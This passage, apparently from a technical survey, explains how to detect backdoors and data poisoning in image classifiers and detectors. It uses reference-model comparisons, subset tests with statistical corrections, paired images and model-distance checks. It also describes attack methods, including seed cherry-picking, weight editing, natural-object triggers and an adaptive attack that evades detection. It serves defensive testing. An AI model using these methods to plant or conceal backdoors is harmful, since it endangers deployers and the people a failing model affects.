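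The amount of variation also depends on the task and the score. *LUMA* (2026), a benchmark of models that label every pixel of an image, reports results for several models trained with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the intersection over union, averaged across classes, was 0.11 points on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, but 0.49 points on ADE20K, which covers many kinds of scene. Scores other than accuracy can be far less stable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds for certified robustness, which measures how often a proof can rule out that a small change to an image would alter its label. A tester therefore has to measure the variation for the model and score in question.

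An attacker can exploit this randomness. If the client's test set is public, the attacker can train the backdoored model many times and deliver the highest-scoring run. The best and worst of Jordan's 60,000 runs were 1.4 points apart, more than enough to offset a loss of half a point. Fresh test images would remove the benefit. When Jordan split the test set in two, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

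Inside a subset, variation between runs matters much less because nothing dilutes the backdoor's effect. A jump of 55 points, or even 10, is far larger than any accuracy standard deviation given here. With small subsets, noise comes mainly from having few images.

### Clean accuracy in published attacks

The arithmetic gives the direct effect of a backdoor on overall accuracy, but the side effect $\delta$ has to be measured in experiments. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a backdoor attack with plain sabotage. For the backdoor, they put a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of some training images and labelled them all as one class. For the sabotage, they left the images unchanged and gave some of them random wrong labels. They trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 images and tested each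 on 2,000.

These are the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) with 20% of the training data poisoned:

| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, random wrong labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

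When the same share of the data was altered, random labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by seven points, while the backdoor lowered it by a quarter of a point. Across all three classifiers and poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the backdoor never changed clean accuracy on MNIST by more than 1.15 points, and in three of the nine cases accuracy rose slightly. Most of these changes could be due to chance, because the standard error with 2,000 test images is around 0.7 points and Khan and Abusaqer used only one random seed. The attack success rate was at least 98.5% in every case.

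Deep networks can show the same pattern as these simpler classifiers. Abad and colleagues trained ViT-B/16, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on ImageNet-1K. Without an attack, its accuracy was 82.41%. With a backdoor triggered by a faint overlay on the whole image, its clean accuracy was 82.27% and the attack success rate was 90.78%, averaged over poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The 0.14-point drop is about as large as the ordinary variation between ImageNet runs.

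In the same experiments, a smaller network, ResNet-18, scored 57.72% on ImageNet-1K without an attack and 65.15% with a *BadNets* backdoor. Poisoned data is unlikely to improve a model by seven points, so the clean run had probably gone badly. A tester who compared the backdoored model only with that run would have concluded that it was unusually good.

Attackers can also skip training and edit a finished model's weights. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes an edit that takes a fraction of a second and needs no data. On DeiT-Small, another patch-based network, the attack succeeded on 99.79% of images that contained two of its three triggers. The edit lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 79.83% to 78.88%. That drop is about five standard errors on the 50,000 images of the standard test, so someone with the original model would notice it, but someone with only the edited copy would see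 a believable score.

### Why attackers can keep clean accuracy

A linear classifier shows why a backdoor can reduce overall accuracy so little. For each class, it multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The dark bottom right corner of a clean MNIST digit has a brightness of zero, so the weights there don't affect the scores. An attacker can make those weights as large as necessary for the target class. Clean digits still get the same scores, but adding a white square to the corner gives the target class the highest score, whatever the rest of the image contains.

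*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) turns this idea into a theorem. It defines a model's memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of sets of inputs absent from clean data that the model can memorize while still classifying clean data correctly. If the capacity for sets of triggered images is above zero, a backdoor is possible, and a capacity of at least $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once. If it is zero, an attacker cannot plant a backdoor by poisoning the data without losing accuracy. Deep networks usually have spare capacity because they have far more weights than their task needs.

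Spare capacity does not help an attacker hide a semantic backdoor whose trigger occurs in the clean data. Overall accuracy on that data falls by the full $p\Delta$, and the attacker can reduce the drop only by choosing a rarer trigger (smaller $p$) or a weaker effect (smaller $\Delta$).

### When clean accuracy does fall

High poisoning rates can noticeably lower a model's accuracy on clean images. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a *BadNets* backdoor lowered the average clean accuracy of ResNet-18 from 76.87% to 68.52%. The average includes runs with 20% of the training set poisoned, or 10,000 of 50,000 images. If the attacker gives all of them the same label, that class has about 20 times as many mislabeled images as its 500 correctly labeled ones.

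Small models have less capacity to learn a backdoor alongside their main task, so a backdoor can lower their overall accuracy more. The largest loss that Khan and Abusaqer found was 3.3 points, for the linear support vector machine on pictures of clothing at a poisoning rate of 20%. The random forest lost 0.1 points under the same conditions. Large models can lose accuracy too. On CIFAR-100, VGG-19 lost 0.6 points to the *BadNets* backdoor and 18 to the overlay backdoor, while ViT-B/16, also a large network, lost none to either.

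Attackers with less control over the data tend to reduce clean accuracy more. Those who can change labels but not images have usually needed poisoning rates high enough to cause a noticeable drop. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) presents a version of this attack that keeps the drop below 1%, so this weakness may not last.

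Attackers who keep every label correct can add their pattern only to images of the target class, which leaves fewer clean examples of that class. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024), the pattern was faint random noise on CIFAR-10 images of a single class. As the number of poisoned images rose from 1,000 to 4,000, out of 5,000 in the class, overall accuracy fell from 92% to 90% and accuracy on the poisoned class fell from 91% to 88%. Checking each class separately would therefore have shown a larger drop in the class the attacker chose.

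## Testing chosen subsets against clean reference models

Images taken at night, in fog or in heavy rain are hard for every vision model, so a high error on a subset of them is weak evidence of a backdoor until the tester compares it with a clean reference model's error on the same images.

### The procedure

1. List the conditions under which a failure would be dangerous or an attacker could arrange one, such as times of day, weather, kinds of road user, objects near the road and dirt on the lens.
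2. Gather correctly labelled images for each condition, from a source that the model's supplier could not influence.
3. Run the suspect model on all the images and record its error on each one.
4. Run one or more reference models on the same images, and compare how much each model's error rises under each condition.
5. Raise the standard of proof to allow for the number of subsets tried.
6. Confirm any subset that still looks wrong on new pairs of images that differ only in the suspected condition.

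The tester should write the list before seeing any results. Step 5 depends on how many subsets the tester looked at, and the ones that seemed normal are easy to forget.

Gathering the images is often the hard part. BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, has labels for weather and time of day, but *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) notes that it has relatively few images of fog. In *ACDC* (2021), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool counted only 23 foggy images among the 10,000 in BDD100K that have every pixel labelled. They recorded their own set of 4,006 images, split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image, or more than 13,000 hours in all.

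Sakaridis and colleagues also warn of severe errors in BDD100K's pixel labels for images taken in bad conditions. Wrong labels inflate both the suspect model's error and a reference model's error on the same images, so comparing the two cancels out much of the effect.

### The double difference

Suppose the suspect model has an error rate of 22% on 500 night images and 6% on 2,000 day images. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, use a standard test for whether such a gap could be chance:

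$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in the two groups of images, $n$ and $n'$ are the group sizes, and $p^*$ is the error rate over both groups together. For the suspect model, $z$ is about 11, far larger than chance would produce. But suppose a reference model with no backdoor has error rates of 14% and 5% on the same images. Its $z$ is about 7, which is also far larger than chance would produce, so the results so far show only that night images are harder than day images.

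Comparing the two rises is more useful:

$$(22 - 6) - (14 - 5) = 16 - 9 = 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The double difference first subtracts each model's daytime error from its nighttime error, which corrects for the suspect being slightly worse in general. It then subtracts the reference's increase in error from the suspect's, which corrects for the difficulty of night. Seven points of the suspect's nighttime error remain unexplained.

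The size of the unexplained gap depends somewhat on how we expect a slightly worse model to behave. By day, the suspect model makes 1.2 times as many errors as the reference. If the same ratio held at night, its error would be 16.8%, which leaves 5.2 points unexplained instead of 7. A gap that disappears under one of these calculations is weak evidence of a backdoor.

The tester can get a sharper answer by using the fact that both models ran on the same images. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, suggest treating two models as one whose loss on each image is the second model's loss minus the first's. In the example, an image scores 1 if only the suspect gets it wrong, −1 if only the reference does, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is 0.08 at night and 0.01 by day, so the gap between the means is again seven points. Welch's t-test divides the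 gap by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{night}} - \mu_{\text{day}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{night}}/n_{\text{night}} + \sigma^2_{\text{day}}/n_{\text{day}}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the scores. If 60 of the night images and 80 of the day images defeat both models, the standard error is 1.6 points and $t$ is 4.5. Chance would produce a value that high about three times in a million. A tester who treated the two models' errors as unrelated would get a standard error of 2.5 points and a $t$ of only 2.8.

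### Why one reference model is not enough

That calculation allows for chance in the choice of images, but training is also random, and this can change accuracy on a subset much more than overall accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was smaller for other kinds of damage, at 0.8 points for altered contrast, 0.7 for motion blur and 0.3 for altered brightness. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones.

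Variation of this size matters for a gap of seven points. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) allows for it by adding each model's variance between training runs to the squared standard error. If night error varied by 2 points from run to run, the standard error in the example would rise from 1.6 to 3.2 points and $t$ would fall from 4.5 to 2.2. If it varied by half a point, $t$ would be 4.1. The tester has to train several reference models to find out how much the error varies.

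Averaging several reference models also gives a steadier baseline, but it doesn't reduce the random variation from the suspect model's own training run. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, a seven-point gap is at most 3.5 standard deviations, however many references and images the tester has.

A cruder check ranks the suspect among the reference models by how much each model's error rises at night. It makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. If the suspect is clean and was trained with the same recipe as 19 reference models, it has a one in 20 chance of showing the largest rise.

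### When no clean reference exists

Many buyers have no trusted recipe for training a reference model. They can compare the suspect model with some other model, but any such comparison can miss a backdoor or suggest one that isn't there.

| Substitute | How it can hide a backdoor | How it can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the same model | It may already contain the backdoor | The update may have improved daytime accuracy at the expense of night |
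| Another vendor's model | Both vendors may have used the same poisoned dataset or pretrained model | The other vendor may have trained on far more night images |
| Small model trained on the tester's own data | It may be so bad at night that the suspect looks normal | Its training images may come from the same roads and camera as the test images |

An earlier version of the model is most useful for checking an update, as Chung and colleagues also describe. If an attacker poisoned only the latest batch of training data, comparing the two versions should isolate the effect of the poisoning.

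When the reference models come from other vendors, it helps to have several. If four unrelated models each lose between 8 and 10 points at night and the suspect loses 16, one vendor's choice of data is unlikely to explain the difference. If the four models' losses range from 5 to 20 points, the comparison is inconclusive.

### Correcting for the number of subsets

A tester who tries enough subsets will eventually find one that looks bad by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $m$ tests is $1 - 0.95^m$, which is 34% for eight tests and 95% for 60. Combining conditions makes the number of tests grow quickly. Forty conditions taken one, two or three at a time give 10,700 subsets, and adding combinations of four brings the total to 102,090, although many of these would contain no images.

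The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, $m$. To keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, the tester flags a subset only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance, is at most $0.05/m$. This works even if the subsets overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

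The six errors in ten affected images from the previous section have a p-value of about three in a million. That is significant when 10,000 subsets are tested, because the threshold is five in a million, but not when 100,000 are tested, because the threshold drops to one in two million. In 100,000 independent tests of a clean model, chance would produce at least one result this extreme about 26% of the time, compared with 3% in 10,000 tests.

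A large enough effect remains significant after accounting for any realistic number of subsets searched. Reese and colleagues tested a model that sorts satellite photographs by type of facility. For each type, they tried 288 time-of-day windows and kept the one with the largest $|z|$. For military facilities, this was 8:00 to 9:00, with $|z| = 14.3$.

For smaller effects, the Bonferroni threshold can be so strict that the test misses real failures. *Statistical Inference* (2016) gives this as one reason why statisticians introduced the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subsets. To keep this rate below a level $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the first $k$ subsets.

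Suppose four of ten subsets have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.018, and the other six have p-values above 0.1. At the 5% level, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, which flags two subsets. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four, because the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.018, is less than 4 × 0.05/10 = 0.02. The extra two are worth flagging at the screening stage, where a false alarm only means checking a subset again.

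The gain may be small when the tester is looking for a backdoor. If only one subset fails, its p-value has to be below $q/m$, the same threshold as Bonferroni's. The procedure helps more when a failure shows up in several overlapping subsets, such as night, night on motorways and night in rain. But the overlap makes the tests dependent, which can weaken the procedure's guarantee. *FreaAI* (2021), which describes a tool for finding weak subsets automatically, leaves that problem to future work.

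p-values also favour large subsets. The same shortfall in accuracy gives a lower p-value in a larger subset, and *FreaAI* treats this as an advantage because larger subsets tend to point to more fundamental problems. Chung and colleagues also prefer large subsets, for their effect on overall performance. A tester looking for backdoors has the opposite interest, because an attacker is likely to choose a rare trigger. If a small subset has an alarming double difference but misses the threshold, the tester should collect more images of that condition before dismissing it.

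### Confirming a failure on paired images

Images that share one condition usually share others. Night images may come from different roads than day images and show fewer pedestrians. In the satellite result, the model's error on military facilities also differed sharply between map zones 36 to 40, which cover 30 to 60 degrees east, and the rest of the world. If the image times are in universal time, as satellite timestamps usually are, 8:00 is about 10:00 to noon local time in those zones, when many imaging satellites pass over. Selecting images by hour may therefore give many of the same images as selecting by place, and the hour may have no effect of its own.

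Paired images, which show the same scene with and without the suspected condition, can separate such explanations. Suppose that, in 400 day-night pairs, the suspect model fails on only the night image in 60 pairs and on only the day image in 8, so its error rate is 13 points higher at night. The reference model fails on only the night image in 30 pairs and on only the day image in 6, so its error rate is 6 points higher at night. The double difference is again 7 points, but this time a difference in roads or traffic cannot explain it.

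A clean reference model is still necessary, because a change of light alone can disturb a clean model. *SparseWAM* (2026) used an image editor to make 400 image pairs for each of four changes to daytime driving photographs: removing the car in front, adding a pedestrian, turning day into night and adding rain. It then measured how far each change moved a model's internal representation of the scene. For DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose vision model, night and rain moved the representation more than twice as far as adding or removing a road user.

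An image editor can also make unintended changes. If it erases a distant cyclist while darkening the scene, the original label is wrong for the new image. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check that the original and edited images show the same scene and that the edit made the intended change. A person should still look at the pairs that decide the result.

Pairs of real photographs avoid editing errors but match less exactly. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route in bad conditions and again by day in clear weather, and matched the frames by GPS. Other vehicles and pedestrians had moved between the two drives. The camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the night pairs are better matched than the others. The team labelled only the images taken in bad conditions, so a tester would have to label the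 clear daytime images.

If the pairs confirm the failure, the tester can change one detail at a time to narrow down the trigger. The blue rider and the yellow bicycle in the *BadDreamer* experiments are examples of such changes.

### The mystery shopping study

The procedure described so far needs test images that meet the failing condition. Berta and colleagues investigated whether comparing a model with reference models can reveal a semantic backdoor without them. They imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer, sends a training provider a dataset and a complete training recipe, and checks the returned model for a backdoor. Even an honest provider could not reproduce the authority's own model exactly, because details such as the order of parallel calculations vary. The authority therefore trains a pool of models to learn how much honestly trained models differ.

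Each pool in the main experiments had 14 clean models, trained with different random seeds, and 14 poisoned ones. To poison a CIFAR-10 model, the researchers added pictures from outside the task to one class, for example fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". The clean and poisoned models were both about 94% accurate on the ordinary test images, and attacks on the poisoned models succeeded about 90% of the time.

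Since accuracy could not separate the two groups, Berta and colleagues compared the raw scores that models give each class before converting them to probabilities. For each image, they computed one minus the cosine of the angle between two models' lists of scores. The distance between the two models is the standard deviation of these values over all the images. The authority computes the suspect's median distance from the clean models in the pool and calls the suspect poisoned if this median exceeds a threshold set on the other models.

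The table reports Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect test scores 1. It also covers Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and models with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a model harder to fool. Where a cell has two figures, they are for weaker and stronger adversarial training, in that order.

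| Method | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00, 0.86 |
| Distance on generated images | 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00, −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

K-Arm, an established detector, probably failed because it looks for a small trigger pattern, and pictures of fruit share no such pattern. The distance method worked on ordinary test images with no fruit in them, so the backdoor must have changed the models' outputs on those images without lowering their accuracy.

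The differences between the first two rows come down to a few models, since with 28 models a J of 0.86 means 26 correct decisions and a J of 1.00 means 28. Berta and colleagues also chose their distance measure after trying 100 combinations of image set, distance and summary statistic, partly on the same pools, which may have inflated the results. Ordinary test images still gave a J between 0.86 and 1.00 on three other network designs, but only 0.43 on a dataset of dog breeds and 0.50 on one of faces.

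Although this seems to contradict the table, the study's abstract recommends generated images because a provider who knows about the test can prepare for it. In the adaptive attack that Berta and colleagues tried, the provider trains a clean model, then trains the poisoned model to copy the clean one's outputs on ordinary images, so those images reveal much less.

To get round this, the authority uses the suspect model to generate images. It looks for images that the model confidently assigns to a class but represents internally quite differently from a real example of that class. For the model with fruit in its horse class, this produced fruit-like images.

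Generated images outperformed ordinary test images in a test on 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, with 15 of the poisoned models using the adaptive attack. With a pool of 28 models, generated images scored 0.68 and ordinary test images 0.39. With a pool of 180, the scores were 0.72 and 0.48. Ordinary test images are therefore a good choice when the provider doesn't expect the test, but generated images are safer when the provider does. The models that copied most closely also had weaker backdoors, so an attacker loses some effectiveness by hiding the backdoor. Berta and colleagues excluded adaptive models with an attack success rate below 25% from this test, and they acknowledge that a better adaptive attack may exist.

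The method takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as training a single model, although the authority can reuse the pool of reference models as long as the test task stays secret. The distance doesn't require labels, so a tester could also compute it separately for each subset, though the study did not try this. A provider who cut training short to save money might also fail the test.

### Natural Trojans and the question of intent

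Ordinary training, without any tampering, can also give a model a weakness that looks planted and can be exploited like a backdoor. This is called a natural Trojan. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tennis ball, which can make an ImageNet model classify a picture of something else as "tennis ball" when added to it.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 image and language models downloaded from the internet and found 315 such vulnerabilities, with at least one in every model. They concluded that the make-up of the training data was the main cause. In one standard image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made the model assign 94% of ImageNet's validation images to a single class.

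Natural Trojans may also explain some of the false alarms in TrojAI, where research teams competed to identify poisoned models. In most rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged the same 4–14% of clean models. In some rounds, these models tended to have had stronger adversarial training. This seems to conflict with the mystery shopping study, where adversarial training generally made detection easier, though the detectors there worked differently. Reese and colleagues did not establish that the misjudged models had exploitable weaknesses. They prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "Trojan" implies intent.

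A trigger's strength might help distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Reese and colleagues searched for the most damaging patches they could find against clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. Apart from patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that analyse computer code, where natural triggers were weaker than planted ones and changed the models' internal representations less. But the 94% patch that Tao and colleagues found shows that a natural trigger can be very strong. The traffic-sign models had some training against such attacks, which may account for part of the difference.

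Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about what natural data look like. They pasted hats onto training photographs of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The model learned to favour "cat" whenever a hat appeared. An unaltered dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats could produce much the same model.

An unusual error on a subset shows that the model has a defect, but not that anyone put it there deliberately. Showing intent requires other evidence, such as altered images in the training data, unexplained code in the training software, or records of who changed the data or code. Even if the failure disappears when the tester retrains without one supplier's images, that supplier may have just been careless with labels.

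The cause of a defect may hardly matter when deciding whether to deploy a model. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both. A pedestrian whom a car fails to detect at night is also in the same danger whatever caused the failure, so a dangerous defect should block deployment even if nobody planted it.

This rule needs a threshold, because Tao and colleagues found a natural backdoor in every model they examined, and a ban on all exploitable weaknesses would leave nothing to deploy. The buyer has to judge how often the condition will occur and how much harm the failure would do. Rarity offers little protection if someone planted the failure, since an attacker can stage a condition that would almost never arise by chance. More night images may fix an ordinary weakness at night, but if a supplier planted the weakness, the buyer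 also has reason to distrust the rest of the model and everything else from that supplier.

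## What subset tests show in image classifiers and object detectors

Subpopulation attacks are the simplest case for a subset test because the failing images are ordinary, so the tester mainly has to group them correctly.

### Subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues define the attacked group with a filter function $F$, which returns 1 for an image in the group and 0 for any other image. Let $f$ be a model trained on clean data and $f_p$ a model trained on the same data plus the attacker's additions. Two numbers describe the attack:

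$$\text{target damage} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[f_p(x) \neq y] - \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y] \mid F(x) = 1\right]$$

$$\text{collateral damage} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[f_p(x) \neq y] - \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y] \mid F(x) = 0\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ with true labels $y$. Target damage is the rise in error inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise in error outside it. The attacker wants target damage to be large and collateral damage to be close to zero. Subtracting collateral damage from target damage gives the double difference from the previous section, with $f$ as the reference model. Testing is harder in practice because the tester doesn't know $F$ and has no exact counterpart of the suspect model to use as a reference.

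The attacker in these experiments can add images to the developer's training data but can't change or remove existing ones. They don't know exactly which images the developer has, but they have a similar collection. They train a network on it and use a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 100 groups, each containing images that the network represents in similar ways. They then give images from one group the same wrong label and add them to the developer's training data.

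On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training images, adding 126 mislabelled images raised the error on one group by about 74 percentage points. If this group is as common in the test set as in the training data, it makes up about 50 of the 10,000 test images. A clean model with a typical error rate of 14% would misclassify about seven of them and the poisoned model about 44, a difference large enough to see without a significance test.

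Overall accuracy gives a much weaker signal. A 74-point rise in error on 0.5% of the images adds only about 0.4 points to the overall error. Collateral damage, which averaged 1.3 points for the five worst-hit groups, would add more than 0.4 points. A tester with good reference models might notice the total increase, but would take it as a sign of a slightly worse model, not one that fails almost completely on 50 images.

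Jagielski and colleagues also attacked models that predict gender from photographs of faces. Adding 29 images to a training set of 7,000 raised the error on one group by 50 points. The table gives the average rise in error for the five worst-hit groups at each ratio of the attacker's images to images already in the group.

| Model | 0.5 added per image | 1 added per image | 2 added per image | Collateral damage at 1 per image |
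|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 16.3 points | 32.7 points | 48.0 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 29.4 points | 61.6 points | 62.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Faces, only the last layer trained | 9.4 points | 13.2 points | 33.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Faces, all layers trained | 24.4 points | 38.5 points | 43.2 points | 2.9 points |

These figures probably overstate the typical damage, because they describe only the worst-hit groups. The face group attacked with 29 images would have only about 25 images in the test set, so a rise of 50 points means about a dozen extra errors. Among 100 groups of that size, chance will make the worst result look more severe than the real damage.

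The groups that clustering finds often have no simple name. One group of faces was mostly older white men. Another combined bearded men, men with darker skin and possibly some white men in dim light. A tester who sorts faces by age or ethnicity would therefore capture only part of an attacked group, along with many unaffected images. If the group made up a quarter of the tester's subset, a 74-point rise would shrink to about 18 points. The tester could still detect that easily with a few hundred images, but a 15-point rise would shrink to less than four points.

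An attacker can also choose a group by its recorded age and ethnicity. This did less damage than choosing a cluster, raising error by an average of 19.2 points over the five worst groups, compared with 33.5 points for clusters under the same conditions. Still, in one age band, accuracy on people whose ethnicity was recorded as "other" fell from 100% to 60%. A tester with the same records could find this failure directly.

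The attack is also weaker when the attacker doesn't know what kind of network the developer will train. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the CIFAR-10 groups with a different kind of network, the damage to the worst groups fell to about 16 points.

### Why the attack is hard to prevent but possible to measure

Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no training method can reliably resist a subpopulation attack. They assume that the data consist of $k$ separate groups and that there are only two possible labels. They also assume that the learner is "locally dependent", meaning it gives every member of a group the same label based only on that group's training examples, and that it uses the label that produces fewer errors in the group.

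The attacker takes the smallest group in the training data and adds a copy of every example with the opposite label. The group now has as many wrong labels as right ones, and nothing in the training data shows which are which, so the learner has at most an even chance of choosing correctly. With $n$ training examples in $k$ groups, the smallest group has at most $n/k$ members, so the attacker needs at most $n/k$ additions.

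They may need far fewer additions. If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the underlying population, $2\alpha n$ additions are enough with probability at least $1 - e^{-\alpha n/2}$. With 1,000 examples in five groups, the first bound allows for 200 additions, but if the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 are enough with a probability of over 99%.

Real networks only partly fit these assumptions. A network can learn from similar images in other groups, and accuracy never fell to zero in any group that Jagielski and colleagues attacked, even with two mislabelled images for every correct one. But the defences they tried were unreliable. TRIM, for example, repeatedly removes the training examples that the model fits worst. It eliminated a 48-point rise in error on one group of faces, but on another group the rise went from 24 points to 26. When most labels in a group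 are wrong, the model fits the correctly labelled examples worst, so TRIM can remove those instead.

Another defence, activation clustering, looks for unusual clusters in the network's internal representations. It found every poisoned face image but discarded about a quarter of the training set to do so, and the rise in error fell only from 22 points to 19.

The theorem applies to a learner that has only the poisoned data. A tester with trusted labels for the attacked group has the information that the learner lacks, and can therefore still measure the damage. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set as a way around their result, but add that whoever builds it has to know which groups an attacker might choose. A tester who includes the right group can reject the model or correct the labels, even though no automatic method could have learned the right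 answer from the poisoned data.

### Which groups and models are most exposed

Two later studies looked at why some groups are easier to attack than others, which could help a tester decide which groups to check first. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) counted how many poisoned examples it took to make a model misclassify at least half of a group. They tested linear classifiers on artificial data and tabular census records, but not on images.

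Nearly all groups were easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily. When the classes were well separated, the difficulty depended more on the group, including its position relative to the rest of the data. The best general predictor of difficulty is how closely a model that gets the group wrong can match the clean model's fit to the clean data. If it fits almost as well, a few poisoned examples are enough to shift training towards it. This is a problem for anyone relying on overall scores, since the groups that are easiest to attack are likely to be those whose failure lowers these scores the least.

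Rose and colleagues also looked for descriptions, such as a level of education, that would identify the vulnerable groups in advance. They found descriptions that worked for some groups but had trouble generalising them.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 poisoning experiments to test how a model's size affects its vulnerability. One of their three datasets was CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs with recorded attributes such as hair colour and age. They trained three sizes of the same type of network to predict gender, and flipped the labels of some people in a chosen group. The largest and smallest networks suffered about the same damage when there were as many flipped labels as correct ones, but the damage to the largest network was 22% greater when there were twice as many.

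The effect was stronger in text. In one group of 314 online comments, the attack raised a very small language model's error by 2 points and a larger one's by 82. Gupta and colleagues think large models have enough capacity to learn a separate rule for a small group, whereas small models have to treat that group like similar data. Capacity mattered most for medium-sized groups. Large groups were vulnerable in every model, and the smallest were hard to poison in any of them. In the photographs, attacks on the smallest groups raised error by about 9 points on average.

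This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 result, where the attacked group made up only about 0.5% of the training data, but Jagielski and colleagues had chosen that group because a network already represented its members in similar ways. Mislabelling some of them therefore easily changed the network's predictions for the rest. People who share a hair colour and an age band may have little else in common. In a driving model, a rare but varied condition such as "cyclist in rain" could likewise be harder to poison than one particular style of traffic sign. However, CelebA is the only image dataset in either study, and Gupta and colleagues divided it into just eight groups, so the evidence for leaving any group out of a test is weak.

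### Everyday objects as triggers

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* describes semantic backdoors that made a model label green cars or cars with racing stripes as birds. To a tester, these are similar to subpopulation attacks because the failing images are natural and make up a small part of one class. If the model failed on all six or so green cars among the 1,000 cars in the CIFAR-10 test set, the error on cars would rise by about 0.6 points. This is less than the standard error of about 0.7 points for a class with a normal error rate of 5%.

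Testing the green cars separately would give a clear result even with so few images. At a normal error rate of 5%, a model would get all six wrong by chance only once in 64 million tests. If a clean reference model also often misclassified green cars, the result would be weaker evidence of a backdoor, but both models would be unlikely to call them birds by coincidence.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) showed that public image collections already contain the photographs an attacker needs for this kind of backdoor. Many photographs contain two objects, such as a motorcycle and a person's jeans. Without taking or editing any photographs, an attacker can relabel all the motorcycle photographs that include jeans as another class, and the model can learn to associate jeans with that class.

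To find suitable triggers, Wenger and colleagues built a network of object types, with links showing how many images contain both objects. A good trigger often appears with many other objects. Those objects should seldom appear with each other, because otherwise the model may learn to associate them, as well as the trigger, with the attacker's class. In Open Images, a large public collection, they identified jeans, chairs and wheels as suitable triggers. The wheel backdoor affected classes such as ambulances, wheelchairs and number plates.

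Models trained on ten classes from Open Images, with 20% of the training data poisoned, had an average attack success rate of 68%. Their accuracy on clean images was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. This seven-point drop could alert someone who had a reference model without a backdoor, but it wouldn't show what was wrong.

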